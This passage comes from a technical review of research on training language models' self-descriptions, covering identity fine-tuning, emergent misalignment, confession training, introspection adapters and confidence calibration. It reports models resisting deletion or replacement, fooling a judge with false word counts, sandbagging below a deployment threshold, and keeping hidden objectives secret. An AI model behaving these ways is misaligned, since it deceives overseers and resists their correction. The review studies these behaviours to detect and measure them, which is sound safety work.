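| Running process | 29 | 62 | 7 |
| Family | 39 | 82 | 58 |
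| Goal | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Preferences | 97 | 91 | 67 |

The published gains are close to the gaps between the last two columns. Compared with the original models, training raised resistance by 18 points for weights, 32 for the process and 43 for the family. Resistance did not rise for goals, and resistance to new preferences fell by 6 points. However, gpt-oss-120b distorts the comparison because, before training, it gave a decision in only 14% of the weight-deletion samples and mostly declined to answer. Excluding that model, the gain for goals is about 16 points, and resistance to new preferences stays at 98%, where it had almost no room to rise.

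The training also looks much less selective when the original models are the baseline. In the appendix figures, 14 of the 20 off-target rejection rates fell, and the average size of an off-target change was 24 points, larger than the average target effect of 18. Hao and Ho nonetheless write that a model's stance towards the other attributes is "largely unchanged". Models trained to identify with their family became willing to accept almost any other loss. Their resistance to weight deletion fell from 53% to 5%, and to new preferences from 97% to 41%. A developer who wanted only to settle what "I" means would also have changed the model's answers to most proposals to modify it.

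Training on any definition except the running process also made gpt-oss refuse less often, and it gave a decision in at least 88% of the weight-deletion samples. Hao and Ho exclude undecided replies from the rates in their main results, so this large off-target effect does not appear there.

Individual models sometimes changed in the wrong direction. Before training, Gemma rejected the end of its running process every time, but after being trained to describe itself as that process, it did so only 22% of the time. Hao and Ho trained each version with only one random seed, so it is unclear whether a second run would have given the same result.

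The evidence is stronger in a second test, in which the model chooses what to carry over to a new deployment. Models trained to identify with their weights ranked the exact parameter values first in 90% of their answers, compared with 5% for the original models.

### Copies and successors

A running process exists only once, but the same weights, goals or preferences can exist in many places. So Hao and Ho asked the models about identical copies of themselves and a more capable successor they were supposedly building. The figures are percentages averaged over the five models.

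| Trained to identify with | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves copying itself | Trains the successor as its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 | 4 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 | 11 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 | 48 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 | 44 |
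| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 | 43 |
| Running process | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 | 10 |

The first column measures something close to the target effect, since the training answers state, for instance, that anything with the same weights is the model. The other columns measure effects further from that target. Models that identified with something copyable became more willing to let a copy replace them and less willing to let an unrelated model do so. They also approved copying themselves about three times as often as the original models did, although the scenario gave no practical reason for a copy.

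Results varied widely around that average. Gemma approved copying itself in 69% of cases before training and in 12% or fewer after training on any of the five definitions. The original gpt-oss refused to answer in 28 of 32 cases. Hao and Ho counted these refusals here as not approving, so its approval rate rose after training partly because it answered more often.

The original models chose a successor that takes its instructions from the operator 96% of the time. After training on family, goal or preferences, this fell to between 41% and 46%. The paper describes the models as making the successor their continuation "against the operator's instruction", but the scenario contains no instruction on this point and states that the model is deciding how to configure the successor. The shift is still large, and it matters for safety because the training data contained no expressed wish to survive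 or spread.

### Whether a stated choice counts as behaviour

These models wrote which option they would choose, without deleting, copying or training anything, and another model recorded the answer. Hao and Ho acknowledge that this measures stated preference, although elsewhere they call the results behaviour.

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their actions show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by treating general principles as stated preferences and decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios as revealed ones. By that definition, the choice to reject a deletion is a revealed preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object to this usage because a model has no reason to think that it really faces the choice in a hypothetical scenario. In their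 own experiments, choices have consequences. For example, a model that chooses to sort the longer of two lists must then sort it.

The stricter definition is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new self-description will affect a model's work, because consistent answers alone don't show that it will. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes for each model and subject predicted about 94% of held-out choices, yet the subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap". *SurvAIval* (2026) tested agents that could use tools. Their words matched their actions in only 43% of the 1,831 episodes where they acted to preserve themselves. When agents had to take an unwelcome step themselves, they usually didn't refuse outright, but they still blocked the outcome in 82% of the self-preservation cases. A forced choice between "approve" and "decline"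 could miss this kind of resistance. The 43% covers only episodes that involved self-preservation, so it doesn't show how often agents' words and actions match in ordinary work.

In some systems, however, the model's answer directly controls what happens. If a program waits for the model's approval before it deletes a file, answering "decline" stops the deletion, much as a refusal stops a request. Hao and Ho's main test comes fairly close to this, because they tell the model in the system prompt that the messages concern "real operational decisions". They asked the questions about copies and successors with only a standard line about being a helpful assistant. The approval results are therefore reasonable evidence of how a model would act if someone used it to approve changes. The successor results are better read as more self-reports, until somebody gives these models the tools to configure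 a successor and records what they do.

### Identity answers after harmful training

The third study starts with models whose self-descriptions had already changed by accident. Tagade and colleagues were studying emergent misalignment, and the harmful training left most of their models without a stable answer to "Who are you?" (see the section on spreading effects). To measure the variety, the researchers grouped each model's answers by similarity of meaning. The original models' answers formed one or two groups, but after harmful training the answers formed many more, whether the similarity threshold was loose or strict.

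One of the datasets contained only unpopular tastes in art. Training on it still made the models' descriptions of themselves less consistent, so data need not be obviously harmful to have this effect.

These scattered answers are compatible with the result from Weckauff and colleagues, whose Qwen models almost always chose the description of a misaligned AI after training on risky financial or bad medical advice. Tagade and colleagues also used both subjects, but an open question allows dozens of different answers, far more than a choice between two descriptions. A model can give inconsistent answers about who built it and still reliably describe itself as harmful, so an auditor who asked only one of these questions would miss part of how training changed the model's self-description.

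Tagade and colleagues also removed the short system prompt that tells Qwen its name, which the training software normally adds to every example. Harmful training then caused less misalignment on all three datasets, and less than half as much for financial advice. They conclude that harmful training needs a coherent character to disrupt. If the later tests included the prompt, a simpler explanation could be that the model was answering in a different context from the one in which it learned the bad advice.

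### Training a model to recognise its own writing

If harmful training disrupts a model's self-description, training that strengthens the self-description might undo the harm. Tagade and colleagues tested this with 2,000 examples. Each showed a news article and two summaries, one written by the model and one by Claude 2.1, and the model had to identify its own by answering "1" or "2". They applied this training to GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B after harmful training, and compared it with training on three ordinary datasets of the same size: correct financial advice, correct medical advice and general knowledge questions.

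The misalignment measure was the average of four scores: the error rate on TruthfulQA, the share of bad answers to eight open questions, and two scores from scenarios in which the model could sabotage a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The model had no tools in these scenarios, so the last two scores also measure stated choices.

In GPT-4.1, training on unpopular tastes had raised the average from 0.03 to 0.49. All four corrective datasets brought it down to between 0.05 and 0.08. Self-recognition training left the highest error rate on TruthfulQA, 0.25 compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others. Correct advice worked best in both Qwen and Seed. Self-recognition worked worst in Qwen but beat general knowledge in Seed. The results from the ordinary datasets show that a model can recover without any training about itself. If a researcher had tested only self-recognition training, the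 recovery would have looked like strong evidence that self-description controls behaviour.

A further control trained the model on word counting, a task unrelated to identity or good advice. In Qwen, this reduced the misalignment caused by training on unpopular tastes and on financial advice, but not on medical advice. The first two kinds of training had made Qwen worse at counting words, while the third had made it better. The researchers suggest that corrective training works when it restores an ability that the harmful training damaged. This fits the results, but three datasets in one model are little evidence for a general rule.

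The evidence for self-recognition training is stronger when that training comes before the harmful training. In GPT-4.1, self-recognition was the only one of the four datasets that later kept all four misalignment scores below those of the unprotected model. Correct advice made the TruthfulQA score worse, and in Qwen it led to more misalignment after training on risky financial advice than having no protection. Correct medical advice protected Seed better than self-recognition did against bad financial advice, but self-recognition never did substantial harm. These results are the best evidence in the study that training a model about itself has an effect of its own.

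### Random labels and borrowed self-reports

Tagade and colleagues then tried to damage self-recognition directly. They kept the articles and summaries but assigned the answers "1" and "2" at random, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance. In Qwen and Seed, adding this training before or after harmful training led to worse misalignment than harmful training alone. They have no measurements for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's safety checks rejected the resulting models. They treat the rejections as a sign of severe misalignment, but a rejection does not show how severe the problem was or what caused it.

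Random labels remove the correct information about authorship, but they also train the model on a task that nobody can learn. The study has no matching control with random answers to a question unrelated to identity, such as which of two summaries mentions a city first. Without one, the extra misalignment could come from training on noise. Each of these models also had harmful training at some stage, so the results don't show that confusion about identity can by itself make a model misbehave.

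In another experiment, the researchers collected self-reports from a misaligned GPT-4.1 and trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on them. The fresh model became slightly more misaligned on average than a model trained directly on the original bad data. The increase came entirely from the monitoring and colleague scenarios, while the fresh model's open answers and truthfulness stayed closer to normal. Training on self-reports from an unmodified GPT-4.1 had no such effect, which rules out that training on just any self-reports causes the problem.

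This result does not show that the *content* of the self-reports matters. Other research has found that training on a model's output can pass on its traits even when the text has no visible connection to them, and Tagade and colleagues consider this a likely explanation. Training on the misaligned model's answers to unrelated questions, such as questions about cooking, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

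Self-reports can also protect a model from becoming misaligned. When the researchers mixed self-reports into the training data on unpopular tastes, GPT-4.1 became less misaligned than when they mixed in ordinary examples or trained it with a system prompt that called it evil. Combining the self-reports with that prompt reduced misalignment further, but the model also learned fewer of the unpopular tastes, which may explain some of the protection.

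The protection also varied with the harmful dataset. It was weaker against training on insecure code, which had left GPT-4.1's usual answers about its identity intact. Tagade and colleagues infer that training on self-description helps most when the harmful training has disrupted self-description, but they base this on only two datasets in one model.

Weckauff and colleagues took models with harmful training and trained them further on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, or on 600 in which it denies it. Both sets reduced harmful answers by similar amounts. A third set, in which the assistant claims self-awareness, did not have the same effect, so extra training alone was not enough. In the first two sets, the assistant calmly discusses its nature as an AI, and this may have strengthened its normal character whichever answer it gave.

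When the claims of consciousness came before the harmful training, the models later described themselves as more misaligned, but their harmful answers hardly changed. This is the closest result to what a developer would hope for, which is to change self-report without changing conduct. But it covers only three harmful datasets in one model. All three had made the model give harmful answers often, so its description of itself as more misaligned may have been more accurate than its earlier one.

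### Capability and disposition

Only Ishikawa and colleagues offer much evidence about capability. In small models, they found that training that encourages talk of feelings and training that discourages it usually produce capability scores within 2 points of each other. How much either kind of training reduces capability compared with leaving the model alone remains unknown. Hao and Ho had each original model write the reasoning for its own training examples, so that the new data would match its usual way of thinking. They say that this leaves reasoning quality almost unaffected, but they ran no capability tests. Tagade and colleagues did not run a general capability benchmark after their interventions either. None of these studies directly tests whether a developer can change a model's identity answers and keep the same coding ability.

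The evidence on disposition is less reassuring. Training models on factual-sounding statements about what "I" means changed whether they would approve their own modification or replacement, often with larger changes on subjects the training did not target. Training on self-recognition changed how models responded to later harmful data. These effects are mostly on written choices. Their direction varied between models, so a developer cannot predict them from the wording of the new self-description. It is safest to assume that they are most likely on questions close to the self-description, such as shutdown, copying, monitoring and who gives the orders. A coding benchmark contains none of these questions, so a model's score could stay the same even if its answers to all of them changed.

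## Training a separate report on the model's own answer

In the experiments so far, researchers trained models to answer questions about themselves differently, and other answers often changed too. In a more cautious design, the model answers the user as usual, and the developer then asks it for a separate report on that answer. If training changes only the report, the developer gets a more honest account of the model's work without changing that work.

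### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such method, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a "confession". In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

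During training, a separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, which in practice means how complete and accurate it is. The answer has its own reward for qualities such as correctness, style and safety, and the confession's score doesn't affect it. A model that cheats on a test therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and gets more for admitting it. The model would have a reason to hide its faults if admissions lowered the answer's reward, and it might learn to make mistakes that are easy to confess if they raised it.

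OpenAI tested the model on datasets designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating, inventing facts and ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of failures it confessed to therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 91% if the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, but 56% if it did so in a tenth of them. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake.

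*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a somewhat improved training run, compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as the reason for a failed objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because it rarely accused itself falsely even before training.

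Results got worse on one test, which measures sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In this test, the model reads a warning that a model scoring above 50% will not be deployed. In most of the missed cases, the trained model confessed to submitting wrong answers but did not say it did so to stay below the threshold.

### A judge that the model can fool

If a model can learn to fool the judge of its answers, it might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge to grade both. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted the false count. As training went on, the judge missed more of the failures, but the share of failures that the model confessed rose to nearly 100%.

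Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the chances of reward. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of writing a program that works and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating pays. When it confesses, it only has to point to the code that fools the tests. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and d the probability that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more whenever

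a > d

so a judge that accepts half of all false denials can still teach honesty, provided that it accepts more than half of all true admissions.

The experiment supports this argument in the case of a failure that is easy to demonstrate. But a model might also get better at describing a trick because it uses the trick more often. A run with the same weak judge but no reward for confessions would show how much of the improvement came from confession training. The model kept cheating in its answers, and OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

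However, a may be larger than d only where claims are easy to check. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would notice only 1% of the time, while an honest explanation is so complicated that the judge would reject it 10% of the time. Then a is 0.90 and d is 0.99, so training rewards denial. The model could also confess a few trivial faults and leave out the serious one, which would look honest to a judge that had not found it.

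Barak and colleagues reply that checking an admission is easier than searching a whole answer for faults, because the judge knows where to look. They add that the more blatant and deliberate the misconduct, the easier it should be for the model to supply evidence. This is a good answer for blatant cheating, but not for the subtle tampering in the example. In that case, much depends on how well the model can predict what the judge will catch, since a model that cannot predict this has a stronger incentive to admit everything. A developer could help by giving the judge more computing time than the model, or by penalising omissions heavily. Barak and colleagues call their central claim a hypothesis, and they accept that a model might answer developers' questions honestly without reporting problems they did not think to ask about.

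### Separate rewards and shared weights

Keeping the rewards separate removes any incentive to change the answers for the sake of the confession. The answers may still change, because the same weights produce both. The confession's reward applies only to the confession's words, but the resulting weight changes also affect any answer whose gradient overlaps with the confession's (see the section on spreading effects). A model that practises listing unmet instructions might start checking for them while it writes its answer, which most developers would welcome, or it might fill its answers with caveats. Blandfort and Pawar saw an unintended shift of this kind when they trained Llama to predict its own answers.

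Barak and colleagues see the shared weights as an advantage. Through attention, a model writing a confession can draw on its internal activations from writing the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. A separate monitoring model would have only the text. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether models' confessions are more accurate about their own answers than about another model's. If they are, sharing weights makes confessions more informative, but it also means no one can guarantee that confession training leaves the answers unchanged.

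To measure the effect on the answers, a developer would compare the model with one trained the same way but without confessions. OpenAI trained such a control, but its announcement gives no task scores for the two models, so it does not show that the answers stayed equally good. OpenAI also describes the experiment as small. A longer run would change the weights more and could have larger side effects.

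### From admitting errors to admitting objectives

A simpler method, self-report fine-tuning, provides more evidence about side effects. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the replies, so it learned to sometimes give false answers and to admit it when asked.

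The researchers then tested whether this honesty carried over to a very different situation. In four long tasks, the system prompt gave the model an objective alongside the user's request and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, the model had to book travel for a group of visitors while secretly favouring an expensive airline. Afterwards, the researchers questioned the model about its objectives and scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the questioning catches most hidden objectives and raises few false alarms.

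The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective when asked directly, for an F1 score of 0. The trained model scored 0.98. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The trained model still carried out its hidden objectives about as often as it had before training.

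The wording of the question affected F1, which was only 0.32 for one version that asked whether the responses were harmful and 0.55 for another. Some of the objectives were not obviously harmful, and Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training has also made models reluctant to call themselves unsafe.

They found no significant loss on three difficult tests: graduate-level science questions, a mathematics competition and a broad set of expert questions. But the trained model often gave short answers without showing its reasoning, which lowered its scores until they added an instruction to reason step by step. Customers who leave out that instruction may get worse answers. The mathematics competition also has only 30 problems, too few to detect anything but a large loss.

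Other side effects were clearer. On 247 prompts in which a user's request conflicted with a system instruction, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. On new questions like those in the training data, it gave false answers 39% of the time. The researchers had trained it to give false answers, but someone who saw only the three capability tests would not have known.

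The drop in obedience also complicates the main result. The instruction to keep the objective secret was a system instruction, so a model that follows such instructions less often will reveal more. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the effect but was probably not its main cause. They say a proper test would need tasks in which honesty doesn't break an instruction.

When the researchers left out the false answers and trained the model only on the admissions, it kept obeying system instructions, but it revealed no details of its hidden objectives, and detection fell sharply on two tasks. GPT-4.1 could already tell with 99% accuracy whether a school-level answer was true, so the admissions taught it almost nothing new. Training on the false answers alone lowered that accuracy to 72%. The researchers suggest that learning to lie damaged the model's honesty, and that repairing the damage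 produced the wider effect.

The admissions also had to match what the model believed. In another experiment, the researchers chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to correctly call that answer false produced little honesty about hidden objectives, but training it to call the answer true, which it believed, restored much of the effect.

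The side effects need not reach users, because an unchanged model can do the work while the trained copy only reports on it. Li and colleagues also tested this arrangement. The original GPT-4.1 did the work, and the trained copy was given the record and answered the questions as if it had done the work itself. F1 on the main question fell only to 0.90, although the copy was easier to mislead when its instructions included an innocent cover story.

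All of these objectives were written in the system prompt, so an honest model only had to repeat them. A tendency learned in training does not appear in the conversation, and a model may have it without being able to describe it.

### Behaviour without an honest account

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trained behaviour can persist while the model's account of it changes. The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly opposing the regulation of AI. All 56 show their behaviour much more often than the original model, but their answers rarely disclose it when they are asked. The researchers built these models to test auditors and checked the chosen behaviours, but not every other ability. For those behaviours, at least, a denial is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

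### Introspection adapters

If the reporting ability is trained into a separate LoRA adapter, the developer can attach the adapter to question the model and remove it afterwards. The deployed model's weights don't change, so the training has no off-target effect on it. However, the combined model may not describe the deployed one accurately.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, began by fine-tuning hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One copy adds spelling mistakes when someone asks it to correct spelling, for example, and another plays down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter on all these copies together. With Δᵢ as the change that gave copy i its behaviour, each weight matrix becomes

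W + Δᵢ + A

Only A, the introspection adapter, changes during this stage. When A is attached to a copy of the model, training makes a correct description of that copy's behaviour more probable. Since the same A has to work for every copy, it cannot simply memorise one description. In a final stage, the researchers trained A to make accurate descriptions more probable than invented ones.

The researchers tested the adapter on the 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues, whose behaviours it had not learned to report. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. However, ten guesses is generous, and an investigator still has to work out which one is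 right.

False reports make that difficult. On two models trained to sandbag, 33.0% of the adapter's replies mentioned sandbagging or something similar, against 15.8% on comparable models that did not sandbag. At those rates, if one model in ten sandbags, a single such reply raises the probability that a model is sandbagging only from 10% to about 19%. The signal still has some value, because ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama, which had no implanted behaviour, many of the adapter's reports described behaviours from the training set.

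Accurate reports could also be incomplete. One test model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in an automated grader. The adapter revealed 16 of the model's 52 behaviours, while questioning the model without it revealed two. But the adapter's reports never mentioned the goal behind these behaviours, which was to score well with the grader. Nine other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. The adapter helped to identify that seven of them failed to refuse harmful requests, but its reports never mentioned the code.

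The models already seem to contain much of the necessary information. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. This fits Bozoukov and colleagues' earlier finding that a very small change is enough to produce accurate self-reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapter mostly brings out an existing ability, but they don't claim that the models observe their own workings.

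### An adapter for each model

An adapter trained on one collection of models may fail on other models. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. It succeeded completely on a model that inserts French phrases into English replies but failed completely on one that switches to French. When they retrained the phrase-inserting model to behave the same way but with different LoRA settings, the adapter's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10.

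Their alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), is a new adapter for each model under examination. They run the model on its own fine-tuning prompts and on neutral prompts, and subtract the average activations to get a direction v, much as in activation steering. They then freeze the model and train the adapter on general questions about its behaviour, minimising

L = L_text + relu(0.2 − cos(h, v)) + 10 · relu(τ − cos(h, s))

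with the last two terms averaged over several layers. Here h is the model's activation while it answers, cos is the cosine similarity, and relu(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. L_text keeps the replies fluent. The second term pushes the model to keep the learned behaviour active while it describes itself, and the third stops it from performing the behaviour instead, such as by replying in French. The direction s separates describing from performing, and τ is a threshold for each layer. Reporting collapsed when the researchers removed any one of the three terms.

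Kutsyk and Zieliński asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies described the behaviour. SAR averaged 0.66 and the introspection adapter 0.39. A wrong behaviour appeared in 29% of SAR's replies and 59% of the adapter's. An AI judge assigned these labels. Labels from six independent raters suggest a smaller improvement, with the adapter inventing 1.3 to 1.7 times as many behaviours as SAR. The comparison included a control with no hidden behaviour, which had learned only to give thorough answers. SAR described that tendency for 72% of the questions. The adapter described it for 36% and mostly invented quirks for the rest.

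SAR needs the model's fine-tuning data, and an auditor who has the data might discover the behaviour by reading it. The method is more useful if it reports what the model learned instead of what the data contains. To check whether it does, the researchers trained a SAR adapter on five checkpoints of the model that switches to French. The success rate was at most 0.08 at the two checkpoints where the model had barely learned the behaviour, and above 0.50 once the model performed it reliably. This is good evidence that the reports reflect the model, although it comes from a single behaviour. Both kinds of adapter often got the behaviour right but invented the condition that triggers it, so an auditor could learn that a model switches to French but not when.

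### Reports on unplanned side effects

Most of these tests used behaviours that researchers had deliberately put into a model. A developer who changes a model's stated identity or confidence needs to know about unplanned changes. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and measured how much fine-tuning had raised or lowered each one's willingness to help with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report the change in each category of harm. They tested a standard introspection adapter and their own design, which processes the original model's output and the fine-tuning's contribution separately.

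The table shows how often each method correctly identified whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-14B and the second for Gemma 3 12B. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

| Test | Always give the commonest answer (%) | Probe (%) | Standard adapter (%) | New adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 65 / 54 | 66 / 51 | 72 / 53 | 73 / 61 |
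| Familiar models, new categories | 44 / 45 | 65 / 65 | 62 / 61 | 67 / 61 |
| New models, new categories | 48 / 51 | 45 / 47 | 47 / 44 | 56 / 52 |

The last row is closest to a developer's problem, since neither the model nor the type of harm is familiar. There the new adapter scored 8 points higher on Qwen than always giving the most common answer, but only 1 point higher on Gemma. The probe also did about as well as the adapters on familiar models, so Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores do not show a clear practical advantage for self-reports. Unlike the probe, the adapters can describe a change in words, and their descriptions were much better than those of the fine-tuned models without an adapter. A developer could use such a description to decide which safety tests to run first, but the accuracy on new models is too low to justify skipping any tests.

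## Training a model to state different confidence

Stated confidence is one of the most promising targets for changing what a model says about itself without changing what it does. A developer can check it against results, which is much harder with a report about a hidden goal, and it can change while the model's answer stays the same. Several research groups have trained models to state their confidence more accurately.

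### Measuring calibration

Researchers commonly measure calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence cᵢ, written as a fraction, and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

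Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are correct. Its ECE is 0.30 and its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33. If training makes the model state 60% for the same ten answers, its ECE drops to zero and its Brier score to (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. Accuracy stays at 60%. This is the ideal selective change because only the confidence stated after each answer is different.

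A user still can't tell from a flat 60% which answers to trust. If the model stated 80% for five answers, four of them right, and 40% for the other five, two of them right, the ECE would again be zero, but the Brier score would be 0.20. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The flat 60% scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the mix of 80% and 40% scores about 0.71. A fall in ECE may therefore mean only that a model has learned its average accuracy.

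A developer could also rescale a model's stated confidence with a separate program after the model has answered, which requires no training. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, did this with a formula fitted to past results. It cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.357 to 0.185 without changing accuracy. But 69% of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 50%, because a single formula moves all the numbers together. Training has to do better than this to justify the risk of side effects.

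### Training on the confidence score alone

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, tried to train a model's stated confidence without training its answers. For each of about 750 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, they had the model write ten solutions and used the share that were correct as the confidence label. The training text contained the problem, the model's reasoning and answer, a question about how confident it was, and the label. They computed the loss only on the tokens of the confidence statement. They put rank-128 LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each attention block.

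They called the method Confidence-Supervised Fine-Tuning and tested it on two small models. Each cell below gives the figure before and after training.

| Test and model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | 68.7 → 71.3 | 0.207 → 0.057 | 227 → 289 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.9 → 69.6 | 0.193 → 0.055 | 250 → 292 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2 → 56.6 | 0.473 → 0.178 | 417 → 559 |
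| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.0 → 56.4 | 0.379 → 0.259 | 445 → 478 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.2 3B | 65.4 → 69.5 | 0.225 → 0.065 | 211 → 293 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.1 → 56.8 | 0.166 → 0.111 | 106 → 115 |

Calibration improved in every row, including on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and school science questions (ARC-Challenge) that the models had not trained on. Accuracy rose too. The GSM8K gains are at most one and a half standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, so they could be due to chance, but Llama's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is too large to be chance.

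The solutions also became longer and included more self-checking. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, found self-checking in 20% of the trained Llama's GSM8K solutions, compared with under 1.5% before training. For example, the model would write that it should recalculate, then go over its work again. Solutions followed by its lowest stated confidence were on average nearly five times as long as the original model's. The researchers had not rewarded self-checking or supplied examples of it.

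As with confessions, the same weights produce the solution and the report on it, so a loss on the report alone can still change the solution. Jang and colleagues say that asking for confidence after the answer avoids interfering with the reasoning, but their own measurements of length and self-checking show that the reasoning changed.

In a control on GSM8K, a Llama trained with random labels was about as accurate as the original (69.2%), and its solutions grew by only 13 tokens instead of 62. Most of the extra length therefore depended on the labels being informative. The control still achieved two thirds of the full improvement in ECE, which fell to about 0.11. A model can achieve that much by learning to state less extreme confidence levels, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

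The position of the confidence question also matters. When the researchers asked for confidence before the reasoning, the model could make a low confidence score accurate by getting the answer wrong. Its answers became less accurate than the original model's, and accuracy fell sharply unless the researchers added a KL penalty to keep the reasoning and answer close to the original.

Checking its work when it is unsure is a change in the model's behaviour, even if many developers would welcome it. The drawback is that the trained Llama wrote 27% to 39% more text on the three tests, and some low-confidence solutions fell into long, repetitive loops.

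### Rewarding honest probabilities

ConfTuner, a method from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, doesn't need ten solutions per question. It uses one answer and whether that answer was right. If qᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to stating confidence i on a scale from 0 to N, the loss is

L = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

which is the Brier score averaged over the numbers the model might state. When an answer has a probability η of being right, stating p costs on average η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p², and this is lowest at p = η. For η = 0.6, stating 90% costs 0.33 and stating 60% costs 0.24, as in the example with ten answers. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, because the best strategy is to state the true probability.

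Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. They used rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices in every layer. For Qwen and Ministral, the loss covered only the confidence token. Llama needed an additional loss on ordinary text, because without it the model sometimes left out the confidence score or repeated itself. The average ECE over five tests fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were less uniform:

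| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −3.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| GSM8K | −1.2 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| TriviaQA | −2.4 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| StrategyQA | −4.4 | −3.2 | −5.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.4 | +1.4 | +5.4 |

Li and colleagues call the accuracy comparable to the original models', which is fair for Qwen on most tests. But all three models lost at least 3 points on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, so none could pass an equivalence test there with a margin of 2 points. The prompt asked for answers of one or two sentences, which left little room for the self-checking that Jang and colleagues saw and that may have helped their models.

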